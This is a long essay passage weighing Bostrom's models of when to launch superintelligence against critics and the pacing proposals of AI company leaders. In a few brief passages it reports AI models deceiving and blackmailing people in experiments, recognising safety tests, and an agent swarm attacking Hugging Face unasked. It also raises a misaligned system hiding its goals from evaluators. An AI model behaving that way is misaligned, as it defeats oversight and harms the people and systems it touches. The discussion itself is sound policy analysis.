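So far, a year of life in the distant future has counted as much as next year. Many people care less about what happens to them later, and Bostrom represents this with a discount rate of 3 percent a year. At that rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years and a life expectancy of 40 is worth about 18, so the break-even risk in the simple model falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent. Even a life expectancy of a billion years would raise it only to about 45 percent. The 97 percent figure therefore depends on people valuing their lives a thousand years from now as much as their lives next year.

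If life after AGI is also twice as good, the break-even risk goes back up to about 72 percent and the waits get shorter. This effect soon levels off. Once life after AGI is much better than life now, the best date depends mainly on the chance of living to see it, and making that life another thousand times better hardly changes the date.

A big improvement in quality of life also reverses the effect of discounting. Impatient people would wait longer if AGI only extended life, because they want to protect the next few decades, but they would wait less if it also made life much better, because they want that life to start soon. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, when the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the best wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if quality stays the same, but shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years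 if life becomes twice as good.

### The diminishing value of extra years

Few people would toss a coin to decide whether they die now or live twice as long. Ten more years are worth much more to someone who would otherwise die at 30 than to someone who would otherwise live to 1,390. Bostrom models this with a curvature parameter, γ, and takes a typical value of 0.26 from health economics. With that value, doubling a lifespan makes it about 1.67 times as valuable, so a person would need at least a 60 percent chance of winning to accept the bet.

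The table adds his assumptions one at a time, each row keeping those above it.

| What the model includes | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
| 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life twice as good | None | 6.7 years | None |
| Diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

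Bostrom says that these additions don't overturn the basic result. That is fair for the middle column, where the wait is always roughly a decade. But in the last column, the recommended wait varies between none and 29 years, depending on two numbers that nobody can measure for the people concerned. Bostrom advises readers of the LessWrong version not to fixate on the specific numbers.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

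How quickly extra benefits lose their value matters far more when AI mainly makes people richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers a utilitarian planner deciding how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. In Bostrom's summary, the best running time depends very strongly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and the planner tolerates much more total risk if AI also reduces mortality.

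A simpler example, not taken from Jones, shows why. Suppose AI multiplies everyone's income by fifty after a single moment of danger. The curvature is again γ, but here it applies to income. One unit is what a person would gain from doubling her present income if each extra dollar benefited her as much as the first extra dollar. A year of life at present income is worth six units.

| Curvature (γ) | Value of a year at fifty times the income | Break-even risk if people get richer | If they also live twice as long |
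|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 39% | 70% |
| 2 | 7.0 | 14% | 57% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 8% | 54% |

When γ is 2, even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of no more than about 14 percent, because people run out of valuable things to buy. Extra years of life lose value more slowly, since each one is another year in which to enjoy the money. In related earlier work, Hall and Jones observed that societies spend a growing share of their income on health as they get richer. The case for accepting a high risk therefore depends mostly on AI extending lives, and much less on it making people richer.

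### Priority to the worse off

Calculations for the average person leave out large differences between people. A healthy 20-year-old could wait decades for a safer launch, whereas an 80-year-old probably couldn't, and someone who is poor or in constant pain has less to lose if the launch goes wrong. Prioritarians think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that on their view the best launch date is earlier than it is for the average person. He considers the objection that poor countries have younger populations, who could wait longer, but says that people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

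It is harder to say which age group is worse off. The old have few years left, but they have already had many. Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50, but there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just because she has lived fewer years, so he rejects the idea that years already lived make a person better off.

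The view that would lengthen the wait most is the one Bostrom calls the "full cup," according to which a life is complete at about seventy and more years add little. An early launch would then put a great deal at risk for the young while offering little to the old. Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which AI might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study counts against the full cup, but it also raises a problem for the surgery analogy, because people who won't give up more than a month for excellent health may be equally unwilling to stake all their remaining time on it.

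### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research probably won't progress at a steady rate. Researchers can't yet examine the system that will matter most, and Bostrom expects a burst of progress once they can test it directly and use its abilities in their work. In his illustrations, the risk falls at 70 percent a year for the first three or four months after AGI exists, then at 25 percent for a year, then at 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and at 2 percent a year after that. Almost half of the risk disappears in the first sixteen months. At the 5 percent rate, the next five years remove less than a quarter of what remains.

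A pause is therefore most valuable just after AGI arrives and before anyone deploys it widely. In the first scenario in the LessWrong version, AGI exists today, and the recommended pause is 1.3 years if the risk is 20 or 50 percent and 6.3 years if it is 80 percent or more. In another scenario, AGI is five years away and safety improves by 5 percent a year in the meantime. If the starting risk is 20 percent, the best plan is to get to AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. If it is 95 percent, it is better not to hurry and to pause for five years after AGI arrives.

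Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to slow down before they deploy it. He also models safety tests that more dangerous systems are more likely to fail. Decision-makers then do best if they use the results to decide when to launch. In one of his scenarios, testing adds about a year and a half to the average wait and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, it shortens the average wait by two years and raises the risk slightly, because a run of good results makes further delay unnecessary.

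The advice to hurry assumes a burst of progress that can happen only if a dangerous system reveals its dangers when examined. But a misaligned superintelligence may understand its situation well enough to hide its misalignment, as the mathematician Olle Häggström points out in *Full speed ahead!* when discussing a different argument. The advice also requires someone to be able to pause before full deployment, and Bostrom himself says that any lead the front-runner has over its competitors is only a few months. If competition makes the pause impossible, hurrying just brings the danger sooner.

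### How a pause can go wrong

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. A pause that comes too early could look pointless and make people less willing to accept one when it would help. Development might continue in secret or in less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security would move the work into the military, with less public oversight. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, progress afterwards might be sudden and harder to control. Enforcing a pause might require a powerful surveillance apparatus, and a temporary ban might become permanent.

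Bostrom is least worried about a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer but brings more of the dangers he lists. A strictly enforced international prohibition might prevent the work from moving elsewhere, but the strict enforcement would make it more likely to become permanent. He sees some promise in a limited agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors.

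One reader complained that many items on the list describe a pause that fails, and that the failure of a pause isn't evidence that acceleration is safer. This is a good objection to using the list to argue for speed. The list is more useful as a guide to designing a pause, and Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

The models do not imply waiting forever, though another reader thought they would. If a model gives a wait of three years and people run it again a year later, it will give a shorter wait, because the risk will have fallen while the threshold stayed the same. But Bostrom does worry that the launch may be put off repeatedly, because the people with influence over the decision will usually be neither very old nor very ill, and each new group of them may have its own reasons to delay.

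### What a year of delay costs

The rates in these models are invented, but the daily number of deaths allows a rough comparison without them, though the arithmetic here isn't Bostrom's. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of everyone now alive. If a successful AGI could have saved them all, a year's delay would lose as many lives, on average, as a 0.75 percent chance of killing everybody. Avoiding one percentage point of risk would then justify a little over a year of delay. On the impersonal view, which also counts later generations, the same reduction would justify more than ten million years of delay, or about 18 years if waiting prolongs the other risks that Ord estimates.

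The comparison also shows that Bostrom's models overstate how many people would die during a delay. They assume that 2.5 percent of people die each year, the constant rate that gives an average of 40 more years of life. In reality, deaths come mostly at the end of life, and the present rate is about 0.75 percent. If safety improves by 10 percent a year, using this lower rate in the threshold formula reduces the acceptable risk at launch from 19 to about 6 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the wait increases from nine years to about twenty. On his other assumptions, the right figures lie somewhere in between, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older.

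The investor Marc Andreessen made a political version of this argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he claimed that slowing AI down causes deaths. This is true if AI will cure diseases that kill people now. But the claim counts only the deaths that come from waiting, and it supports acceleration only for someone who thinks that AI itself is very unlikely to kill people. Even a modest gain in safety, of one percentage point a year, can outweigh those deaths.

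Readers of the LessWrong version also disagreed about whether a regulator who delays a cure harms the patients who die without it. One thought so, and compared the regulator to someone holding a surgeon at gunpoint. Another said the disease kills the patients, and nobody has a right to discoveries scientists haven't made yet. The distinction matters for assigning blame but doesn't change the arithmetic, in which a death counts the same whoever is responsible.

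### What the paper leaves out

Bostrom leaves the impersonal analysis for later work. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation, what we might owe to digital minds, and how to compare infinite amounts of value. He thinks these are important but would obscure simpler points.

A commenter pointed out that the models also leave out any outcome worse than death. They include only ordinary life followed by death, very long life, and sudden death for everyone. He argued that a few powerful people who controlled an obedient superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude, and that a very long life would then be no benefit. The models also assume that everyone gets the longer life. Another reader suggested that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires might get it, which would raise average life expectancy by about four hours.

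Bostrom considers the possibility that medicine will slow ageing without AGI. He says it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would soon drop by 90 percent, but he never estimates how likely this is. A reader thought this a glaring gap in a paper that models safety progress in such detail, since most of the argument for hurrying disappears if another treatment for ageing is on the way. Bostrom replied that better longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but that progress has been slow so far and AI might be what speeds it up. He added that wars, pandemics and a breakdown of order could also kill people during a delay, even if humanity eventually recovered.

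### Who agreed to the operation?

A heart patient can refuse surgery, but Häggström objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent at all, and thinks the omission suggests a "shockingly elitist mindset". He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, though he doesn't require unanimity because that would amount to a ban. He made the same demand in a 2025 paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He expects that most ordinary people wouldn't accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would think it crazy to ask. He cites no survey to support this, but it seems plausible.

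Jan Kulveit made a related complaint in the LessWrong comments, that the analysis lets a utilitarian planner make the patient's decision. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably does decide, and that knowing the risks and benefits helps whoever makes the choice. He also expects the real decision about AI to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. The reply reasonably defends doing the calculation, but it doesn't meet Häggström's demand. People might understand the odds and still say no, and the models don't address whether that answer should be respected.

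Häggström also objects to Bostrom's choice of perspective. Bostrom wrote some of the founding papers on the value of the far future, but now that AGI seems close, he has published an analysis that leaves the far future out. Häggström calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when criticized. If accused of recklessness, Bostrom can say he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for what he chooses to study first. He worries in particular that the paper will encourage Amodei, who has since called for the industry to slow down.

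In his replies to similar complaints on LessWrong, Bostrom says that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He sees it as one component of a more plausible view, or one party in a "moral parliament". He thinks ethics is complicated enough that it helps to examine the parts separately. He concedes that people may well quote the paper carelessly, and adds that his earlier papers worked out the implications of the impersonal view, which is even further from how governments make decisions. One critic answered that Bostrom had argued for his moral assumptions in those papers, whereas in the new one he often leaves out the condition and states that surgery is the right analogy. The paper's conclusion does state this without a condition, although the title and introduction make it clear enough that the argument considers only existing people.

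### Gambling most lives for a few

According to a footnote in the paper, the probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. One commenter thought this undermined the whole argument. By the logic of the simple model, it would be worth killing 97 percent of people now to give the remaining 3 percent another 1,400 years, which nearly everyone would find monstrous. Yet a 97 percent chance of killing everybody is worse for anyone who cares at all about later generations, because killing 97 percent of people would leave survivors who could have children.

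Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when a launch would increase life expectancy, and that calling a 97 percent risk "acceptable" would be misleading. (His own table of these figures is headed "Acceptable AI-risk".) He added that there may be moral reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from allowing technology to advance, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

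These are good reasons to think the comparison isn't exact. They are also reasons to doubt the models. If it matters how people die and how unequal the result is, life expectancy alone can't show that a launch is justified. The commenter pointed out that the problem remains in the more realistic models, which often recommend launching while the risk is still substantial.

### Children and later generations

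People want things for others as well as for themselves. Bostrom discusses an old woman who might gain from an early launch but prefers a later one for her grandchildren's sake. He thinks such wishes roughly cancel out, because young people also have parents and grandparents who can't wait long. This argument works for relatives who are already alive, but it doesn't cover the children people still hope to have or the wish that humanity should continue. When Kulveit raised the wish for the world not to end, Bostrom said that it belonged in the impersonal analysis he had postponed.

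A critic imagined that everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. He said almost any politician would call this a catastrophe, although on a strict person-affecting view it needn't be bad for anybody. He also thought that if earlier generations had followed the person-affecting view, they would have staked humanity's survival on very slim hopes of immortality, and people now alive might never have existed. Another reader doubted that people care so much about the distant future. He said that birth rates are falling and cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people who were asked directly did not find human extinction uniquely bad.

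Even a weak concern for future generations can change the result. The commenter who corrected Bostrom's table also asked what would happen if people now alive were willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait for people now alive is eight months, which gives them an average life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they accept 1,008 years instead, they can wait about eleven years, and the risk is then about 6 percent rather than 19 percent. The same sacrifice lengthens every wait in Bostrom's first table of delays by at least four years, and many by ten to twenty.

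## What the leaders of AI companies promise, and how they use the promise

Bostrom's models address when someone who can launch superintelligence should do so. The people closest to having that choice run AI companies, and some of them have described the good they expect AGI to do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written the most about it. Since 2024 he has used the promise of AI to explain why the dangers matter, to defend building it anyway and, most recently, to ask the whole industry to slow down. Much of his argument also depends on the claim that other people would build AI, perhaps less carefully, if Anthropic didn't, because the promise can't justify all of this by itself.

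### Why Amodei had said so little about the benefits

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), says some people took him for a "doomer" because he talked so much about danger. He gives four reasons for this focus. Market forces will deliver many of AI's benefits whatever he says, whereas people's choices can change the risks a great deal. AI companies that praise AI sound like propagandists. He dislikes hearing their leaders talk like prophets out to save humanity. And people who discuss radical futures tend to bring in uploaded minds and space travel, which makes the subject seem unreal to everyone else.

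The first reason matters most for his later arguments. If the benefits are coming anyway, a company that works on AI can take credit only for making them arrive sooner or more safely. Bostrom's models show why an earlier arrival might matter to people who are old or ill. But Amodei's case for Anthropic rests mainly on safety, so its strength depends on how the company affects the risks.

### A century of progress in a decade

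Amodei avoids the term AGI, which he thinks has attracted too much hype, and writes about "powerful AI" instead. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can do anything a person can do at a computer. It can work alone for weeks, and although it has no body, it can direct laboratory equipment. Millions of copies can run at once, each working ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

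Amodei doesn't expect such a country to transform the world immediately. He asks how much extra intelligence helps when something else is scarce. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. Cells take time to grow, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Scientists may lack data, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits are slow to change. He thinks AI will find ways around many of these limits in time, but not around the laws of physics.

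Amodei's most detailed argument concerns biology, where he used to work. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, accounts for more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make these discoveries, and somebody could often have made them years earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. He thinks this suggests that biology is short of talent more than money or equipment. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast and so fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one.

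The table gives his main forecasts for the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives.

| Area | What could happen | How sure he is |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and health | Prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases; at least 95% less cancer; prevention of Alzheimer's; lifespans of about 150 years | Most confident here, though he expects to be wrong about details |
| Neuroscience and the mind | Cures for most mental illness; better mood and concentration for everyone | Similar, but very uncertain about conditions built into the brain's structure |
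| Economic development | About half of the health benefits reach the poorest countries; poor economies grow by 20% a year | Optimistic about health; calls the growth figure a "dream scenario" |
| Peace and governance | Democracies gain a lasting advantage; courts become fairer and public services better | Sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy or peace |
| Work and meaning | People find purpose in relationships and difficult projects; a new economic system supports them | Has no clear answers, especially on the economics |

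He is less confident about outcomes that depend more on how people use discoveries than on the discoveries themselves. He points out that AI can help both sides of a conflict, and that better propaganda and surveillance would help dictators. He proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure a lead in AI, partly by keeping advanced chips from its rivals, and would offer to share the benefits with countries that supported it. This strategy uses the promised benefits as a bargaining tool, which works only if the coalition can withhold them.

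### What he concludes about risk

Amodei writes that the risks are "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future. Like Bostrom and Ord, he thinks the value of what humanity could lose is a reason to work on safety. But his good future begins within a decade or so and mostly concerns people already alive, so Thorstad's objection that a species in great danger can't expect to last for billions of years does little to weaken his argument. The disadvantage of this shorter timescale is that delay matters more, since losing ten years is trivial over a billion years but would take up the whole decade he describes.

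The claim is also too strong by his own account. Even if nobody misused AI or lost control of it, poor countries might still go without the new medicines, and he says people would still have to fight for democracy. He can keep the claim by counting these failures as risks, but then removing the risks would require much more than making AI safe.

He also says that people need hope as well as fear to motivate them. He offers no evidence for this psychological claim, and it needs testing. But he combines it with a separate claim, that an outcome in which everyone is better off gives rivals something to cooperate for. That could be true even if hopeful essays don't motivate anyone. For example, two countries that both expect to gain from safe AI have a reason to make a deal.

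### What Altman and Hassabis promise

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published a much shorter essay, *The Intelligence Age*, a few weeks before Amodei's. He predicted that everyone would have a team of virtual experts and every child a personal tutor, and that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days". He expected enormous prosperity and, eventually, triumphs such as repairing the climate and settling space. He admitted that the effects of AI wouldn't all be good, and the harm he discussed most was disruption to jobs. His main practical conclusion was that the world needed far more chips and energy. He thought that if AI stayed scarce, countries would fight over it and it would mostly be a tool for rich people.

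Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) announced that the takeoff had begun. He expected intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s, and whole classes of jobs to disappear while the world grew rich enough to consider policies it could never afford before. This time he was specific about safety, saying that developers should first solve the alignment problem and then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in the hands of any person, company or country. That order is sensible, but if the takeoff has already begun, nothing guarantees that alignment will come first, and he didn't explain what companies should do if it doesn't.

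Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told CBS's *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help end all disease, perhaps within about a decade. He worried about malicious users and about keeping control of more autonomous systems. He also worried that the race to build AI would tempt some developers to neglect safety, and he wanted leading companies and countries to coordinate.

The three men promise similar benefits, especially in medicine, but recommend different policies. Altman, in his first essay, asks for more computing power, Hassabis asks for coordination, and Amodei wants democracies to develop powerful AI first. They differ because they disagree about the main obstacle to those benefits, and the size of the benefits doesn't show who is right.

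### When the prize is part of the danger

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, turns from the benefits of AI to its dangers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei asks readers to imagine advising a government on what to do when 50 million geniuses suddenly appear somewhere in the world in about 2027. The geniuses might have hostile goals. If they just obeyed orders, they might help terrorists make weapons or help a dictator seize power. Even peaceful geniuses might put most people out of work or change the world faster than it could adapt.

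He rejects the view that AI is bound to seek power, because he thinks it rests on a vague argument about incentives that people mistake for a proof. But he reports that Anthropic's model, Claude, deceived and blackmailed people in some experiments, and he takes this as evidence that training can go wrong in ways nobody expects. He thinks the odds of success are good if people act carefully, and that success would lead to "a hugely better world".

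The essay also shows how a large benefit can make the danger worse. AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, and Amodei says this makes it very hard for anyone to restrain it, which he calls "the trap". He adds that the medical advances described in his earlier essay could cause trouble, since a treatment that made people more intelligent might also make them unstable or hungry for power. Someone who argues only that a better future is more worth protecting overlooks that the more valuable AI looks, the more people will try to build it quickly.

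In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed stricter rules for AI and looser rules for some of what AI might produce. Outside experts would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could increase the other three. The government could block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. He said stronger measures might be necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

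For medicine, Amodei worries more that regulators will be too slow. A new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European approval process, and he expects AI to produce far more candidates than the agencies can handle. He wants the agencies to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting computer simulations in place of some animal tests, or records from past patients (which he calls "synthetic control arms") in place of some control groups. This proposal is useful because getting treatments to patients two years sooner would save the same lives as inventing them two years sooner, without leaving less time to make AI safe.

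Some people in the industry had been saying that AI needed better marketing. Amodei rejected this and said that people are worried because the risks are real. This fits his original reluctance to advertise AI's benefits, although he described them in a long essay in 2024.

### A delay of a year or two

In January, Amodei called it "fundamentally untenable" to stop AI or even slow it substantially, but by September he wanted to slow it down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) again begins with the benefits, including cures for most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago.

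He had two new reasons for caution. AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

His plan has three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what the others did. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said this didn't mean halting training or technical progress.

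Amodei thinks even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to improve alignment. He says the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about dangerous ones. His view is close to Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth" and has the same weakness, because a capable system may hide its bad goals. Amodei had reported in January that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell during some safety tests that it was being tested.

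His essay treats the delay as compatible with the promise, and rough arithmetic supports him, although he doesn't do the calculation. If the deaths during a year of delay are as bad as a 0.75 percent risk of killing everybody, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 1.5 percentage points, for example from 10 percent to below 8.5 percent. Anyone who thinks that the danger is serious and that two years would greatly reduce it should accept the delay, even if they count only people now alive.

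The change since January is also smaller than it looks. He already said then that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a few years' lead, and that they could use some of that time to build AI more carefully. In September he proposed that they start using it that way.

### Agreement among the companies

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Altman replied that he agreed with Amodei about the need "to pace the frontier". He said that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks and, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, promised to let independent evaluators in. Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the proposal too. President Trump rejected it on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's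 AI and preserve American dominance. Alberto concluded that the slowdown probably wouldn't happen.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) suggested principles for a law. One was a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build later ones. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa* adds that he would exempt safety work from the wait. He also wanted regulators to block models whose safeguards were inadequate for their abilities, but proposed no specific thresholds. He thought the rules had to be compulsory because one company that ignored them could endanger everyone.

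Anthropic's own waiting period is only 14 days, though Amodei said it might get longer. The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Earlier in November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

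In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates how long these measures would delay AI progress. He expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait, applied throughout the period of rapid progress, would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. He thinks the six-week training delay would hold back dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues, though he suspects his model slightly underestimates the effect. These estimates are medians from a very uncertain model, but they are far short of the year or two that Amodei said would greatly reduce the risk.

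Häggström (2026) says in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the 14-day offer nearly left him speechless. He supposes that it might take six more generations of Claude for self-improvement to reach a critical level, in which case 14 days for each generation would add up to twelve weeks.

Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants much more. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, longer than the American lead over China, and so will probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer of an agreement was serious, and would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. Even then he would go as slowly as he could without losing. Amodei still thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable. They could agree completely about the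 benefits of AI and still disagree about a pause, because Amodei thinks developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, and Lifland doubts that anyone is a year or two away from knowing how to align a superintelligence.

### Would a careful company make AI safer?

In the November essay, Amodei explains why he thinks Anthropic should exist. He thinks the odds of AI going well depend on how people build it, and he compares the usual question, whether AI's benefits are worth its risks, to asking about a roll of the dice with fixed odds. Since several companies and countries can build AI, he argues, a careful company can reduce the total risk by inventing safety methods that others copy and by showing that a company can act responsibly and still succeed commercially. He calls this a "race to the top".

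For example, when people choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

This argument depends little on the size of the benefits. It would work just as well for a moderately useful technology that somebody else was sure to build. If only Anthropic could build AI, enormous benefits would be a reason to wait until it was safe, unless people now alive would lose too much from the delay. The step from "the benefits are vast" to "we should build it" therefore depends on competition. Vast benefits do make it more believable that others will try to build AI, since they attract competitors.

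Amodei admits that although a company has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead, getting ahead also speeds up the whole field. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe would otherwise be 20 percent at launch, and that it falls by a tenth with each year of safety work, one of the rates in Bostrom's tables. If the company's presence brings the launch forward by six months, the risk rises to about 21 percent, so the company's good example has to lower it by more than one percentage point to make up for the lost time. If the launch comes three years earlier, the risk rises to about 27 percent, and the required reduction is more than seven points.

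Nobody has measured how much Anthropic affects its rivals' safety practices or their speed. In January, Amodei said that if one company doesn't build AI, others will do so "nearly as fast", which implies that Anthropic hasn't accelerated the field much. But if the company could affect its rivals' safety practices, it could also affect their speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that rivals imitate both, so Anthropic encourages them to race to superintelligence as well as to compete on safety. He thinks the safety gains don't justify the faster race if even the best practices are still inadequate, especially since a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees that it can, but thinks it would have less influence than the leader.

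At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei described the years since he and his colleagues left OpenAI as almost a "side-by-side experiment" in two ways of running an AI company. Comparing the two can show which company invested earlier in safety research, but not how quickly OpenAI would have moved without Anthropic as a competitor, which a real experiment would need to establish.

The argument about competition also changed in September. Until then, each company could say that its rivals would carry on if it slowed down. Once Altman, Musk and Hassabis had all supported pacing, companies could no longer take that for granted, although supporting a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out.

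The remaining objection to a delay concerns authoritarian countries. Alberto thinks China is so far behind that the West could slow down and keep its lead. Lifland expects the lead to be too short for the delay he considers necessary. Both could be right, because a lead long enough for Amodei's delay of a year or two may be much too short for Lifland's delay of many years. If so, the threat from China is a weak objection to a modest delay but a strong one to a long delay without an agreement.

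### The money

Amodei's company, Anthropic, earns more if people believe AI is enormously valuable and trust the company to build it. He acknowledged this problem in 2024, when he wrote that too much "talking your book", or promoting what you own, is bad for the soul. EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace,’ Is Like a* accepts that money, fame and power are among the motives in the field but rejects the cynical view that the essay was only a sales pitch. Quartz said his January essay read partly as a "positioning statement", because he warned about trillions of dollars while running one of the companies competing for them.

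The suspicion grew when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Alberto mentions that some readers took the September essay for marketing ahead of the sale, though he chose to take Amodei's worries at face value. Anthropic went public in November, and its shares briefly fell below their initial price. When Amodei announced the 14-day wait at the end of that month, he had shareholders to consider as well as rivals.

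There is also evidence that he isn't only selling. He has asked for a government to have the power to block his own products, and all of Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks it sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when that hurts the company.

A person's motives don't make an argument wrong, but they matter most where outsiders have to take that person's word for something, and the case for a careful company contains several such claims. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but investors, employees and customers would all have reasons to prevent it from reaching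 that conclusion. Embedded evaluators are a partial answer, because they can check what the company does without relying on what its leaders believe, but they can't determine whether the world would be safer without the company.

### Trusting to the last minute

*The Adolescence of Technology* opens with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask an alien civilization how it survived its technological adolescence. Amodei ends by saying that humanity has a way of finding the strength and wisdom it needs, "seemingly at the last minute". On LessWrong, *On the Adolescence of Technology* jokes that this is Amodei's strategy, that he runs a company called Anthropic, and that the strategy also works for Inspector Clouseau and Buffy the Vampire Slayer.

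One reader took this as a pun on the "anthropic shadow", the idea that people can look back only on a history that humanity survived. If humanity had failed at the last minute, nobody would be left to record it, so a long run of narrow escapes may be poor evidence about the next one. The reader doubted that this effect is real. But even without it, there are few past cases to learn from, and in none did people have to control something more capable than themselves.

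Amodei's plan includes more than the hope in his last paragraph. He follows that hope with a warning that there is no time to lose, and in the same essay he supports new laws, controls on chips and research into how models work. But the hope affects how much risk seems acceptable along the way. A company that keeps building while it looks for a solution is relying to some extent on a happy turn, which Tolkien thought nobody could count on.

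In September, Häggström compared the industry to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He described Amodei's plan as slowing down to 50, and after the November essay he changed the figure to 85. He advised stopping the car instead. Slowing down helps a driver who will see the edge in time to brake, but in fog that thick, nobody can tell when the car will reach it.

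## Aiming at a very good future and not only at survival

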